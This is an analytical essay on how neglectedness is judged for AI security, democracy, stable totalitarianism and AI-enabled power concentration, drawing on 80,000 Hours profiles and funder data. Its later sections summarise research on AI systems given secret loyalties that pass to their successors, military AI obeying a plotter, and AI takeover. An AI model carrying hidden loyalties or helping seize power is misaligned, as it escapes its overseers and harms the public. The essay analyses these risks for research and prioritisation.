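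She considers the work on rogue AI "very neglected" and thinks people outside the AI safety community are highly unlikely to take it up. She also considers the work on human attackers highly neglected, apart from red-teaming. Responding to AI's cyber capabilities has the most mainstream attention and money, and she expected it to receive more from the US government and from a resilience fund at OpenAI. Her ranking therefore counts money that others will probably spend, as well as what they spend now.

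Chaver does not recommend red-teaming, cyber evaluations or critical infrastructure as a top priority. She thinks all three are important, but "relatively well-resourced with funding, talent, and awareness".

The counts support some of these choices better than others. Red-teaming has 40 to 200 times as many contributors as work on AI that runs without oversight, a difference of three to five points on 80,000 Hours' scale. Cyber evaluations have less than three times as many contributors as work against tampering. That is a difference of less than one point, which errors in the estimates could easily explain.

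Tracking AI-enabled attacks is an odd omission from the shortlist, since it has only 5 to 10 contributors. Judging by the midpoints of the ranges, four of the shortlisted areas have more contributors, and most have at least as many.

Chaver mentions that Google and Anthropic do some of this tracking and are not the ideal organisations for it, but she does not explain why she left it off her shortlist. She may have thought it less important than the items she included. She based the shortlist only partly on the counts.

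Her figure of 150–200 for critical infrastructure clearly leaves out most of the people who protect power grids and hospitals. She appears to have counted only people doing AI-specific work in every row, so she treated the excluded work the same way as the shortlisted work. A field-wide count would make infrastructure look far more crowded, which would strengthen her reason for excluding it.

How neglected the shortlist looks depends more on which work is counted. Chaver acknowledges that she probably missed non-public research, and AI companies do much of their security work in private. Network monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments for running software), which help protect AI models, also come from ordinary cybersecurity. She sees this as an advantage, because newcomers can make concrete progress using the many techniques that able people have already developed. The older field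 therefore raises her estimate of tractability without lowering her estimate of neglectedness.

This is reasonable if the existing techniques have not yet solved the problem. The next worker is more productive if there is a tool that nobody has applied to AI, but has less to do once that tool is in use. Chaver also says the protection customers currently demand can fall far short of what is needed against the most capable states. If so, much of the industry's $247.5 billion buys defences against lesser threats, and its relevance weight for the shortlist is low, though nobody has measured that weight.

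Chaver's survey shows that neglectedness still played a part in the reasoning after a funder had taken an interest in cybersecurity. She applied the criterion within the field, and it counted against the areas where most contributors worked. A critic who says that AI safety funders exempted cybersecurity from the criterion has a stronger case against the 2019 and 2023 recommendations, which included no count of contributors.

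Comparing the parts of one field cannot show that the least crowded ones deserve priority over work elsewhere. Chaver grants that other subfields may be even smaller and at least as important. She also considers it reasonable to object that a superintelligent AI could evade any security measure, that good security may be too expensive or too easy to defeat by persuading people, and that better security could further concentrate power.

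The first group in Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* will focus mainly on a slightly revised version of Chaver's shortlist. The programme pays people for six months to two years while they develop plans for new projects, ideally ones that could grow to $10 million or more. Coefficient Giving says it favours projects that other sources of funding, "including the market", are likely to neglect. The reference to the market matters more in cybersecurity than in biosecurity, because customers already pay for so much of the work.

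The shortage seems to be mainly of people and projects. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* listed AI information security among the "massive gaps" in the field and attributed them to a lack of promising applications. Funding has been growing quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These totals do not separate security from the other areas, and comparing them with Chaver's headcounts would require assuming a cost per person.

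### Protecting AI systems and defending against AI-assisted attacks

Most of Chaver's shortlist is about protecting AI systems from thieves, saboteurs or the AI itself. Securing critical infrastructure mostly means protecting everyone else from attackers, some of whom will use AI. The two kinds of work need separate arguments about neglectedness, because different people pay for them and the existing industry helps one more than the other.

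The most powerful AI models belong to a few companies, and the attackers of greatest concern are states. A company has a commercial reason to guard its models, but outsiders would suffer much of the harm if someone stole one and used it as a weapon. The company may therefore spend less on security than the danger warrants. In its report on securing model weights, RAND concluded that sufficient protection could require large investments "starting today" if AI advanced rapidly over the next few years. Nevo likewise argued for protecting American AI against state-level attackers in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

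Chaver credits the RAND report with shaping a voluntary industry standard that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to in their safety policies. This is a good example of a small amount of early work having a wide effect, though Chaver chose which success to cite. The sources are also closely connected. According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy paid for the report and for the RAND centre that Nevo led.

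Defending against AI-assisted attacks is a much broader task, and the potential victims of these attacks already buy protection. Gartner cited attackers' growing use of AI as one reason it expected security spending to rise. A software patch or a well-configured firewall also works whether or not the attacker used AI, so much of the ordinary industry is relevant. Even with a relevance weight of a tenth, about $25 billion a year would be going to this problem.

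The case for more work on defence therefore depends mostly on the size of the possible harm and on gaps in the market. The essay *Cybersecurity and AI* describes a 2021 ransomware attack that shut a major American oil pipeline for several days and caused panic buying of petrol. It argues that infrastructure failures are rare more because potential attackers hold back than because the systems are secure. IFP, an American think tank, argues that industry has too little incentive to deal with some AI risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. A pipeline company loses revenue when its pipeline closes, but it does not bear the full cost to drivers and other businesses.

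This resembles the argument that the worst pandemics are neglected even though billions are spent on biosecurity. Someone who accepts that argument should at least consider whether the worst attacks on infrastructure are similarly neglected within cybersecurity. Chaver does not, so her low priority for infrastructure is less well supported than her low priority for red-teaming, where she counts people who already work on AI systems.

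80,000 Hours drew a similar line in its career profile *AI security*. In June 2026, the profile described many jobs in the area as conventional cybersecurity with AI tools, work it called useful but "much less neglected, and not our focus". By October, 80,000 Hours had removed the words about neglect but still said such work was not its focus. It also continued to call security a crowded market in which very few firms deal with AI control or state attackers. The profile thanks Chaver, so it does not independently confirm her ranking.

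Attention to AI-assisted attacks grew during 2025 and rose sharply in 2026. In August 2025 the AI Security Forum held a keynote on lessons for patching critical infrastructure from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model, claiming that the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave a few partners access so they could find and fix flaws. According to 80,000 Hours, the Firefox browser team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year.

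Anthropic released a public version, Fable, eight weeks after the announcement, and the US government forced the company to disable it within days on national security grounds. The precise risks remain in dispute, and 80,000 Hours notes that AI may not help attackers more than defenders. An OpenAI employee wrote in the newsletter tl;dr sec that OpenAI had also spent millions of dollars securing critical infrastructure and open-source software, although an employee has an interest in saying so. AI companies have their own reasons for tracking cyber risk that do not depend on how neglected it is. Software Strategies Blog reported that Gartner added the effect of frontier models on the handling of software vulnerabilities to its list of security trends.

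Forecasts of total spending moved much less. In September 2025, Gartner's *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales et al., 2025) predicted that customers would spend $244 billion in 2026, and a year later the firm's figure was only $3.5 billion higher. Between June and September 2026, Gartner raised its growth forecast for just one part of the market, network security equipment, because many firewalls cannot run new forms of encryption. These totals may not include repairs that AI companies fund, since Gartner counts what customers spend. Chaver's headcounts predate Mythos, so her estimates for infrastructure and cyber evaluations are probably too low by now.

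## Democracy and lasting totalitarianism: where existing scholars were counted

Funders and career advisers entered biosecurity and cybersecurity even though both fields were already large. The charge of inconsistency also needs evidence that people in the same community treated the size of an existing field as a reason against working on politics. The closest written evidence is a short 80,000 Hours page, *Safeguarding liberal democracy*, which says that a great deal of effort already goes into understanding and protecting liberal democracies, "from political scientists, policymakers and politicians, historians, and others", and adds that "we're not sure how to improve upon this".

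That page is about democracy in general. 80,000 Hours also has a much longer profile of stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. That problem is closer to AI-enabled power concentration, because most or all of the plausible routes to it involve advanced AI. 80,000 Hours called it highly neglected there, even though many people study and defend democracy.

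### When 80,000 Hours wrote about political scientists

80,000 Hours used almost the same words on 22 June 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when its staff member Arden Koehler posted *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post listed problems that effective altruists had mostly not worked on, drawn from 80,000 Hours' own ideas and suggestions from six advisers. It put democracy under "potential highest priorities", problems that 80,000 Hours thought might be as pressing as its top ones but had not investigated enough to know.

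80,000 Hours later gave democracy a separate page, possibly in September 2022, when it published a batch of problem profiles. The page kept the remark about political scientists and added several paragraphs on AI. 80,000 Hours thinks AI is more likely to be developed with safety and human rights in mind under a democratic government, because such a government has to answer to its public. It also gives the counterargument that an authoritarian government is less subject to commercial incentives and may find it easier to shut down a dangerous project. These arguments cover how a political system affects AI but not the use of AI to seize power, so the remark about political scientists was not a judgment on that risk.

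The ranking has also changed. In June 2022, 80,000 Hours still rated democracy a "potential highest priority", according to the EA Forum topic page *Safeguarding liberal democracy*. By October 2026, the label was "sometimes recommended". 80,000 Hours says it would love to see more people working on the problem, but that they might do even more good on one of its top priorities.

80,000 Hours has also become less confident about what a newcomer could contribute. In 2020 it thought there were "likely to be" promising interventions that few people worked on, but now it says only that there could be some. It ranked democracy in a higher group than economic growth in 2020, and now considers the two about equally promising.

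The number of political scientists alone can't explain democracy's lower ranking, because 80,000 Hours had already mentioned them in 2020, when democracy was in the higher group. The organisation may have lowered its opinion of democracy work for another reason, or just reorganised its labels.

### Crowding and a lack of ideas

In its sentence about existing effort, 80,000 Hours says that many people already protect democracy, which is a claim about neglectedness, and that it doesn't know how to improve on their work, which is a claim about tractability or just about its own knowledge. Even a well-informed newcomer will struggle to find good opportunities in a crowded field. But if an adviser merely lacks ideas, good opportunities may still exist, and someone could find them by reading the research or hiring a political scientist.

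GiveWell was in a similar position with biosecurity in January 2014, but its staff kept looking, and Open Philanthropy offered its first biosecurity grant about a year later. 80,000 Hours has done much less work on democracy and labels its page "exploratory". GiveWell is a different organisation, but its experience suggests that a lack of ideas is a reason to investigate a field further rather than leave it to others.

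80,000 Hours names voting reform and better election security as promising interventions that may be relatively neglected. In 2020 it treated voting reform as a separate potential top priority and explained that so few people worked on it because politicians, who have the most power to change the voting system, have little incentive to replace the one that elected them. This lack of incentive also makes reform difficult, so the neglect partly reflects low tractability.

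Scholars are active even on voting reform. Protect Democracy's *Shaping the Democracy of Tomorrow* reports that the American non-profit organised "hundreds of top political scientists" to speak publicly in support of proportional representation. For a group campaigning for reform, these scholars are allies who make its work easier, although a headcount would include them as competition for a newcomer. They also may not spend much time on the subject, since signing a public statement takes an afternoon.

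The 2020 post also shows how 80,000 Hours treated other subjects with large scholarly literatures. Great power conflict came first on the list, and 80,000 Hours wrote that it had a large literature in political science, international relations, military studies and history. It still wanted more research, because existing peacebuilding measures "aren't always aimed at reducing the chance of the worst outcomes". Biosecurity funders made the same argument about extreme pandemics. 80,000 Hours could have made it about democracy, by asking whether political scientists neglect the most extreme and lasting losses of freedom, but it did not do so in that entry.

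The short post called the governance of outer space an extremely niche area and said researchers could make major progress there just by applying familiar lessons from law and social science. It therefore treated existing scholars as a source of methods in this entry, as a reason for doubt in another, and as people working on the wrong part of the problem in a third.

This apparent inconsistency had no effect on the ranking, because all three problems were in the group of potential highest priorities. The post was also a set of brief suggestions that 80,000 Hours said it was very uncertain about. It had looked for issues that people "thinking from an effective altruism perspective" might be neglecting, and democracy qualified under that count, which is narrower than one that includes every political scientist. 80,000 Hours then mentioned the wider effort and asked readers which of the listed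 problems other groups were already handling well.

### What 80,000 Hours counted against totalitarianism

80,000 Hours published its full profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, in October 2024. It describes a regime that comes to dominate all or much of the world and then entrenches itself indefinitely. Past totalitarian states have fallen because other countries defeated them, their own people resisted, or the regime changed after a leader died or stepped down. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could weaken all three of these forces. A regime with much better AI than its rivals might conquer or coerce them, automated surveillance might find dissidents before they could organise, and an AI system could keep carrying out a dictator's aims after the dictator's death.

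80,000 Hours classed stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge" when it announced the profile on the forum, meaning a problem that may be extremely pressing but has an unclear nature and undeveloped solutions. The profile has the same "sometimes recommended" label as the page on democracy.

80,000 Hours had already called the problem highly neglected in a shorter version that was online in April 2024. At that time it knew of nobody working on the problem full time, and it did not mention spending on related problems. The October version kept the verdict but included that spending, estimating that think tanks and research institutes spend between $10 million and $100 million a year on protecting democratic institutions. It named V-Dem, Freedom House, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and university centres at Stanford and Notre Dame.

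It also considered a much larger count. A totalitarian superpower would be a threat to nearly every other country, so those countries have a strong reason to prevent one. 80,000 Hours suggests that much of what NATO members spend on their armed forces, a total of nearly $1.2 trillion in 2023, should perhaps count as work against totalitarianism. It mentions diplomacy and foreign aid too, including the 13,000 members of the US Foreign Service. The scores below come from applying its neglectedness scale to these amounts:

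| What the count includes | Dollars a year | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Work only on stable totalitarianism | none known | none, because the formula divides by zero |
| Institutes that protect democracy | $10–100 million | 6 to 8 |
| The institutes and 0.01% of NATO military spending | $130–220 million | 5.3 to 5.8 |
| The institutes and 1% of NATO military spending | about $12 billion | 1.8 |
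| The institutes and all NATO military spending | about $1.2 trillion | −2.2 |

One ten-thousandth of NATO's military budgets is $120 million, more than the top estimate for all the institutes together. The neglectedness judgment therefore depends almost entirely on how much of this spending helps. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that extra work would look much less valuable if even a small fraction of the military money went to effective measures. Some of the spending may do harm by driving arms races.

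80,000 Hours decided that very little of the work done by armies and by institutes that study democracy was relevant. In its view, the pathways to the worst outcomes are "not on the radar of basically any of the institutions mentioned". That amounts to giving their work a relevance weight close to zero. 80,000 Hours therefore applied the argument from extreme cases to totalitarianism, although it had not applied it to democracy in general.

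The evidence for such a low weight is not strong. 80,000 Hours says it hasn't "looked deeply at" the work of the institutes it lists, so it can't know very well what they overlook. It also recommends protecting democratic institutions as one of four ways to make stable totalitarianism less likely. If more countries stay democratic, a totalitarian state is less likely to gain a decisive lead in AI. So ordinary democracy work must have some relevance, even if it is not aimed at the worst case.

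80,000 Hours also suggests working at AI governance organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for Law and AI. It left their budgets out of its estimate of related spending, though it thinks governing AI could help prevent a lasting dictatorship. Including them would lower the neglectedness score somewhat. Several researchers had written about the risk without working on it full time. 80,000 Hours cites a long report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on how AI could lock in a regime, and a research agenda by Allan Dafoe that lists "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI.

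80,000 Hours usually corrects for indirect effort under solvability, so its solvability judgment might have made up for what the neglectedness estimate left out. But it considers the problem hard to solve because totalitarian states have fallen through war, resistance and failed successions, which most readers are in no position to influence. It doesn't argue that political scientists or governments have already used up the best opportunities.

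Neither the totalitarianism profile nor the page on democracy includes a count of political scientists. The range of $10–100 million covers the budgets of institutes but leaves out professors who study dictatorship or elections at ordinary universities. If 20,000 people worldwide did such work at a cost of $100,000 a year each, the discipline would spend $2 billion a year and score about 3.4 for neglectedness. Counting only a twentieth of that spending as relevant would lower the figure to $100 million and raise the score to 6. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that existing scholars could make the problem look crowded if most of their work were relevant. 80,000 Hours named these scholars as a reason for doubt on one page and barely counted them on the other, but did not measure their work for either.

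Both judgments could still follow from one rule: count existing work to the extent that it helps with the problem. Political scientists directly study how democracies weaken and survive, so nearly all of that work reasonably counts towards a broad problem such as safeguarding democracy. Much less of it may help against a regime that uses AI to last for millennia. 80,000 Hours did not state this rule, but the difference in scope between the two problems would justify counting the work differently.

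### The calculation behind the lower ranking

80,000 Hours gives its reason for the lower ranking plainly. The "only reason" it thinks stable totalitarianism might not be among the most important problems in the world is that it seems less likely than other possible catastrophes. (It also says elsewhere in the profile that it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it.) Its estimate for roughly the next century multiplies three probabilities:

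chance that technology makes entrenchment possible × chance that someone tries × chance that they succeed = 25% × 25% × 5% = 0.3125%

That is one chance in 320. 80,000 Hours rounds the result to 0.3% and gives the odds as about 1 in 330. Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the 5% is the chance of success for someone who has the technology and has decided to use it. Success means both gaining a decisive advantage over all rivals and entrenching the regime.

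The middle number is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the profile. 80,000 Hours reports that V-Dem classes about half the world's countries as autocratic and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens can't vote for party leaders or legislators. It also describes rulers who tried to avoid death, among them Chinese emperors who took elixirs and Kim Il-Sung, who received blood transfusions from young Koreans. If AI made permanent rule technically possible, a 75% chance that nobody tried would be surprising. Raising only the middle number, to 80%, brings the total to exactly 1%. The original figure would make more sense if 80,000 Hours meant only serious attempts by someone powerful enough to threaten the whole world.

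The last number may also leave out totalitarian governments that entrench themselves in one large country without defeating the others, which they could do even with copied or stolen technology. The calculation excludes this case if the 5% covers only regimes that gain a decisive advantage over other countries. 80,000 Hours thinks that control of a single great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Fewer people would suffer under a regime confined to one country than under a world dictatorship, but a large part of humanity could still live under it indefinitely.

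The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is about 0.5% a century, less than twice 80,000 Hours' figure. The risk is probably not spread evenly, however, because Caplan's estimate depends heavily on events that could come early or late. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if it falls to one.

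80,000 Hours says it is "pretty uncertain" about all of its inputs and invites readers to substitute their own. Raising each of the three inputs by about half would push the result just above 1%. Even a figure below 1% is not negligible for an outcome that 80,000 Hours considers possibly worse than extinction. The upper end of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range for extinction from biological causes was 0.014% a century, less than a twentieth of the estimate for totalitarianism. The outcomes and methods differ too much for that comparison to rank the problems, but anyone who cites low probability as the reason for treating them differently should compare the probabilities in the same way.

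Existing political institutions enter this calculation indirectly. 80,000 Hours says its estimate is low partly because it expects people to try hard to stop a would-be permanent dictator, and adds that readers might work on the problem to make sure this resistance happens. The countries it gave almost no weight under neglectedness therefore help lower the probability, and with it the ranking. The low ranking depends partly on the assumption that other people will act. Counting future resistance is a legitimate way to estimate the remaining risk, since it can reduce the danger without anyone working on the problem today.

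The result also can't be used as the probability of AI-enabled power concentration. A small group could use AI to gain unchecked power without imposing a totalitarian ideology or ruling for millennia, so AI-enabled power concentration must be at least as likely as AI-enabled stable totalitarianism, and could be much more likely.

### Who else called politics too crowded

Few people have made the argument in writing outside 80,000 Hours' profiles, and those who have did so mostly in forum discussions about politics or democracy in general. No AI safety funder, including Coefficient Giving, appears to have published a statement citing the number of political scientists, or the strength of existing political institutions, as a reason to leave AI and political power to others.

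The statement closest to the charge is an undated comment by Koehler, in *All of Arden Koehler's Comments + Replies*. Asked whether effective altruists avoided a political problem because they felt helpless or thought it was not neglected enough, Koehler agreed that this was part of the explanation. Koehler was "pretty excited" about effective altruists doing good work in politics, but called it "a hard sell from a tractability / neglectedness perspective" and warned that it was easy to do bad work. Much like the 2020 post, the comment combines crowding with difficulty. Koehler had also posted that list, so the comment is not evidence that the view was widespread. Koehler was explaining why others invested little in politics, and did not mention AI.

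In *Half the World Is Trying to Promote Democracy; Shouldn't EAs Help Animals?* (2026), Alene, an American animal advocate, claimed more directly that the field was crowded, calling democracy "one of the least neglected causes I can imagine". She worried that effective altruists were about to make it their main focus. She cited street protests, the news, and the concerns of her family and former classmates as evidence. She was comparing democracy with farmed animal welfare, on which very few people work, and did not mention political scientists or AI risk.

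Tobias Häberli agreed with her about neglectedness and argued more fully from existing effort. He saw little reason to expect many easy opportunities to remain, because people had been interested in making democracies stable for decades and centuries. He allowed that work on American democracy might be more tractable at the moment. He also mentioned that most AI would be built in the United States, but he treated this as a reason for American democracy to matter more. He did not discuss whether scholars already study how someone might use AI to take power.

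In another reply to Alene, a commenter called Kes argued that effective altruists could improve how people who already care about democracy spend their money, which resembled the case Open Philanthropy's staff had made for biosecurity. Kes cited Giving Green, which recommends climate charities and had directed $56 million to them, mostly, Kes thought, from donors outside the movement. A crowded field has more money to redirect. Neither Kes nor Open Philanthropy's staff could assume that the people already spending the money would follow their advice, but the argument is no weaker for politics than for biosecurity.

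Other reasons for avoiding politics have little to do with how many scholars study it. In *Why isn't anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events*, Alex_Z (2026) asked why authoritarianism got so little attention at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conferences. Alex_Z listed the likely objections: political turmoil may be short-lived, the subject could drag the community into partisan conflict, its effects are hard to measure, and effective altruists may be better suited to other work. Only the last resembles an argument about crowding, because it could mean that other people are better placed to help.

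One commenter on that post claimed that the Centre for Effective Altruism had not allowed events or talks on democracy at its 2026 conference in San Francisco. The commenter said the centre cited American rules barring charities from election campaigns, but was really afraid of angering the government. They later said that someone at the centre thought the policy had more to do with haste than strategy. This is second-hand testimony from a critic who had helped to run an unofficial event on democracy nearby. If the claim is accurate, political and legal caution, rather than a judgment about neglectedness, kept the subject off the programme.

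Many effective altruists have worked on the subject anyway. The forum's topic page on democracy lists more than fifty posts, including over a dozen from the first five months of 2026. One of those is about how people should update their views on AI-enabled coups. Effektiv Spenden, a German donation organisation, introduced a "Defending Democracy" fund in February 2024. In *How To Safeguard Democracy*, Evelyn H. (2026) drew on existing research about democracy and announced an initiative to develop strategies for protecting it.

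The shortage of written statements is only weak evidence that crowding seldom influences decisions. People rarely publish their reasons for leaving a problem alone, and a funder may turn down a proposal or an adviser may discourage an applicant in a private conversation. Anyone making the charge against a particular funder would need records of these conversations, or testimony from several people who received the same explanation. The published argument comes mainly from a sentence about democracy that 80,000 Hours wrote in 2020. In its later assessment of AI-enabled power concentration, *Extreme power concentration*, the organisation acknowledged that many people work on power in general but based its judgment of neglectedness on the few dozen who focus on the AI-driven risk.

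## AI-enabled power concentration: counting only the AI-specific work

80,000 Hours gives extreme power concentration its highest rating and places it among the world's most pressing problems. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, wrote the profile. She is concerned that AI could let a handful of people make all the important decisions, and she describes three routes to that future that could reinforce each other. A small group could use AI to seize a government or another powerful institution. A company or country could become so rich that existing institutions no longer constrained it. Most people could also lose the ability to understand what was happening and organise against it, for instance if they relied on AI advisers that favoured the companies behind them.

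### Whom Hadshar counted

Hadshar counts a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who work on AI-driven power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time. She excludes the many people who work on power concentration generally, "in governments, the legal system, academia, and civil society", because they are trying to prevent more moderate forms of it. As of September 2025, the only public grant round she knew of was a $4 million programme, though she noted that more money was available privately.

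This count includes only AI-specific work and gives all other work a relevance weight of zero. On 80,000 Hours' scale, $4 million a year scores 8.8 for neglectedness. The headcount could easily imply similar spending. Forty people working half-time on the problem would also cost $4 million a year if a full-time researcher cost $200,000.

Hadshar's estimates of the problem's size and of the number of people working on it both cover only extreme power concentration driven by AI. Her list of solutions is broader. She recommends auditing AI models for hidden loyalties, tightening security inside AI companies, protecting whistleblowers, and building data centres in more democracies. Other people already do some of this for other reasons. Chaver's survey of AI security estimated that 30 to 50 people had contributed to preventing tampering with models, about as many as Hadshar counts in total. Including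 them would roughly double the headcount but lower the neglectedness score by only about 0.6 points.

The officials, lawyers and scholars matter much more, because there are so many of them. 80,000 Hours usually corrects for such indirect effort under solvability, but Hadshar makes no clear correction there. She writes that the problem is so neglected that it's hard to tell how tractable it is, since "so few people have tried anything". That is a fair description of work aimed at the extreme case, but if courts, elections and competition law also help to prevent extreme concentration, there are centuries of attempts to learn from.

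She does consider existing institutions when she asks whether power might stay distributed without further effort. Regulators might respond in time, and voters, civil society and the media will try hard to keep the power they have. In her analysis, they therefore make the danger less likely but don't make the problem less neglected. 80,000 Hours treated them similarly in its profile of stable totalitarianism, although it at least estimated what democracy institutes spend.

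Despite the high rating, 80,000 Hours advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because there are not yet any interventions it would confidently recommend to many people, and badly executed plans could backfire. The exception is people who are well placed to help, for whom it says the problem is "pretty likely" to be the best option. A small field therefore may not have easy openings for newcomers. Šimčikas's warning about start-up costs applies here, because the first people in the field still have to work out which projects are worth doing.

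### How 80,000 Hours' assessment changed

An earlier and much shorter 80,000 Hours profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, had no count of the people working on this risk, no section on neglectedness and no priority rating. It described how AI developers, military leaders or politicians might use AI to take or entrench power, and called for much more work on ways to prevent this. It drew largely on a paper by Hadshar and two colleagues.

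80,000 Hours says it first published its profile of extreme power concentration in April 2025, the month the paper came out, and updated it in December 2025. The April version was probably the shorter page. If so, 80,000 Hours added the headcount and the top rating by December, most likely around September, the date Hadshar gives for her funding figure. By July 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' website listed the problem second among its "core problems", between power-seeking AI systems and engineered pandemics.

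### Why AI might make seizing power easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes the main argument for treating the AI-driven risk as new. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and can fail if enough of them refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all of these jobs, and whoever controlled it would no longer need those people's consent.

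"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three things that would make a coup easier. The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader, such as military robots that put the head of state's orders above the law. The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden allegiance into their successors, which would pass it on until loyal systems were running inside the armed forces. The third is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or hack other people's systems.

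A plotter might combine these advantages. In one of their scenarios, only the president and a few other senior officials can use the best hacking tools, while the military increasingly replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he uses the tools to disable some of the robots and take over others, which he uses to impose martial law.

All of this depends on AI far more capable than anything available when Davidson and colleagues wrote. Much of it also depends on governments and armies handing over important work to AI. The researchers expect armies to be cautious about this, but think that rivalry between countries or a sudden crisis could rush them into it. They also concede that methods for detecting secret loyalties may improve. An auditor could still miss a secret loyalty if the audited company had much better AI or refused access to its training data.

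### Political science as an input

The researchers making this argument draw heavily on political science. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, host Daniel Filan asked Davidson to put AI aside and explain how a coup works. Davidson answered largely from *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh.

According to Singh, a military coup depends on what soldiers expect each other to do. Hardly anyone wants to fight their own side, so most soldiers will back whoever they think is going to win. Soldiers who hate a government may go on obeying it because they expect everyone else to. Plotters have to change that expectation, so they capture radio stations to announce that they have already won, and occupy important buildings to make the claim believable. Another tactic is to gather the top commanders, tell them that they have all agreed to the coup, and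 wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it.

A minority can therefore win even if most of the army would prefer the old government. Davidson thought the same applied to AI, and that it would be enough for 10% of military systems to be secretly loyal to a plotter if the other 90% had been designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

He also described how AI could remove an obstacle that has undone coups. Soldiers who seized power in Ghana eventually gave it back, because dissatisfaction was widespread and they needed the rest of society to keep the country running. With capable enough AI, a new regime might be able to replace the people who refused to cooperate.

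Davidson and colleagues use other political scientists' established findings in the same way, asking what would happen if AI replaced some of the people involved. They cite Milan Svolik on how dictators keep the support they need, Erica De Bruin on how coups succeed and fail, and Michael Ross on why oil-rich governments often neglect their citizens. De Bruin's examples include the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

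| Finding from existing research | What Davidson and colleagues think AI could change |
|---|---|
| Dictators need the support of key groups such as the army | AI loyal to one person could do those groups' work |
| Coups succeed by creating an impression of certain victory | Someone who controlled the military's AI adviser could have it tell every officer at once to support the coup |
| Very small forces have carried out successful coups | A plotter might need to control only part of an automated army |
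| Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers | Cheap AI labour could expand surveillance and selective prosecution |
| Governments that live on oil or mineral revenue are less accountable to citizens | Governments that live on taxes from AI companies could become similarly unaccountable |

This reliance on political science shows that the relevance weight is above zero. Without Singh, De Bruin and the others, Davidson and his colleagues would have had to do much basic research before they could say anything specific about AI. But the reliance doesn't show that the problem is crowded, because existing scholarship makes new work easier to start, as existing security techniques did for the projects on Chaver's shortlist.

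How much existing research carries over to AI-enabled takeovers depends on the kind of takeover. Davidson and colleagues separate coups that use military AI from conventional coups and from backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on their own power. AI would help with backsliding mostly by making familiar tactics easier and more effective. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but look less secure against backsliding, citing Venezuela and Hungary. Scholars of those countries are studying something very close to the early stages of an AI-assisted takeover, so most of their work probably carries over.

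Much less of this work would help if one person already controlled an automated army. Strikes, protests and soldiers' refusals all work by withholding cooperation. The danger is new because AI could let a ruler do without that cooperation, and these defences would then lose most of their force. This is the best argument for giving this work a low weight, and it is more specific than pointing out that political scientists seldom mention AI.

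Other defences could still work in a different form. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy their AI from several suppliers. Rulers have long divided their armed forces so that each part can check the others, a practice called counterbalancing, the subject of De Bruin's book. Someone designing a command structure for military AI would want to know when counterbalancing has worked. But political science has little to offer on detecting a hidden loyalty inside a model, which is a technical problem.

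### Is the risk more neglected than AI takeover?

Davidson has called the risk of AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, but much more neglected. He argues that the risks are comparably important because the two threats are so similar. In both, people build AI that far surpasses human abilities, and it takes control. The difference is whether it does so for its own ends or for a small group that commands it.

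This claim doesn't depend on leaving out political scientists, because the comparison is with AI safety. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to AI safety and security in 2025, nearly 90 times the size of the $4 million grant programme.

The gap in relevant effort is smaller, because some of the same work reduces both risks. Davidson notes that audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of AI systems, openness about their abilities and better security help against both. Hadshar makes a similar point about audits. A count that excludes AI safety researchers therefore overstates how neglected coups are, even if none of political scientists' work is relevant.

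Davidson has also argued that coups are neglected enough to justify work on them even if a takeover by humans were only a tenth as bad as one by AI. With logarithmic returns, that holds if coups receive less than a tenth of the resources and the problems are otherwise alike. The raw figures easily meet this condition. But suppose a tenth of the $351 million for AI takeover also helps to prevent coups. The total for coups would then be about $39 million, or a ninth of the money for AI takeover, and an extra dollar would do slightly more good against AI takeover. This overlap is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true one. If a takeover by humans were just as bad as one by AI, as Davidson thinks it might be, the extra dollar would still do about nine times as much good against coups.

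Most judgments that this risk is neglected come from a few people. Davidson and Hadshar co-wrote the paper, the first 80,000 Hours profile summarised it, and Hadshar wrote the second profile. Specialists are well placed to know who else is working on their subject, but they may miss people who approach it from another discipline or call it something else.

### Funding and staffing by late 2026

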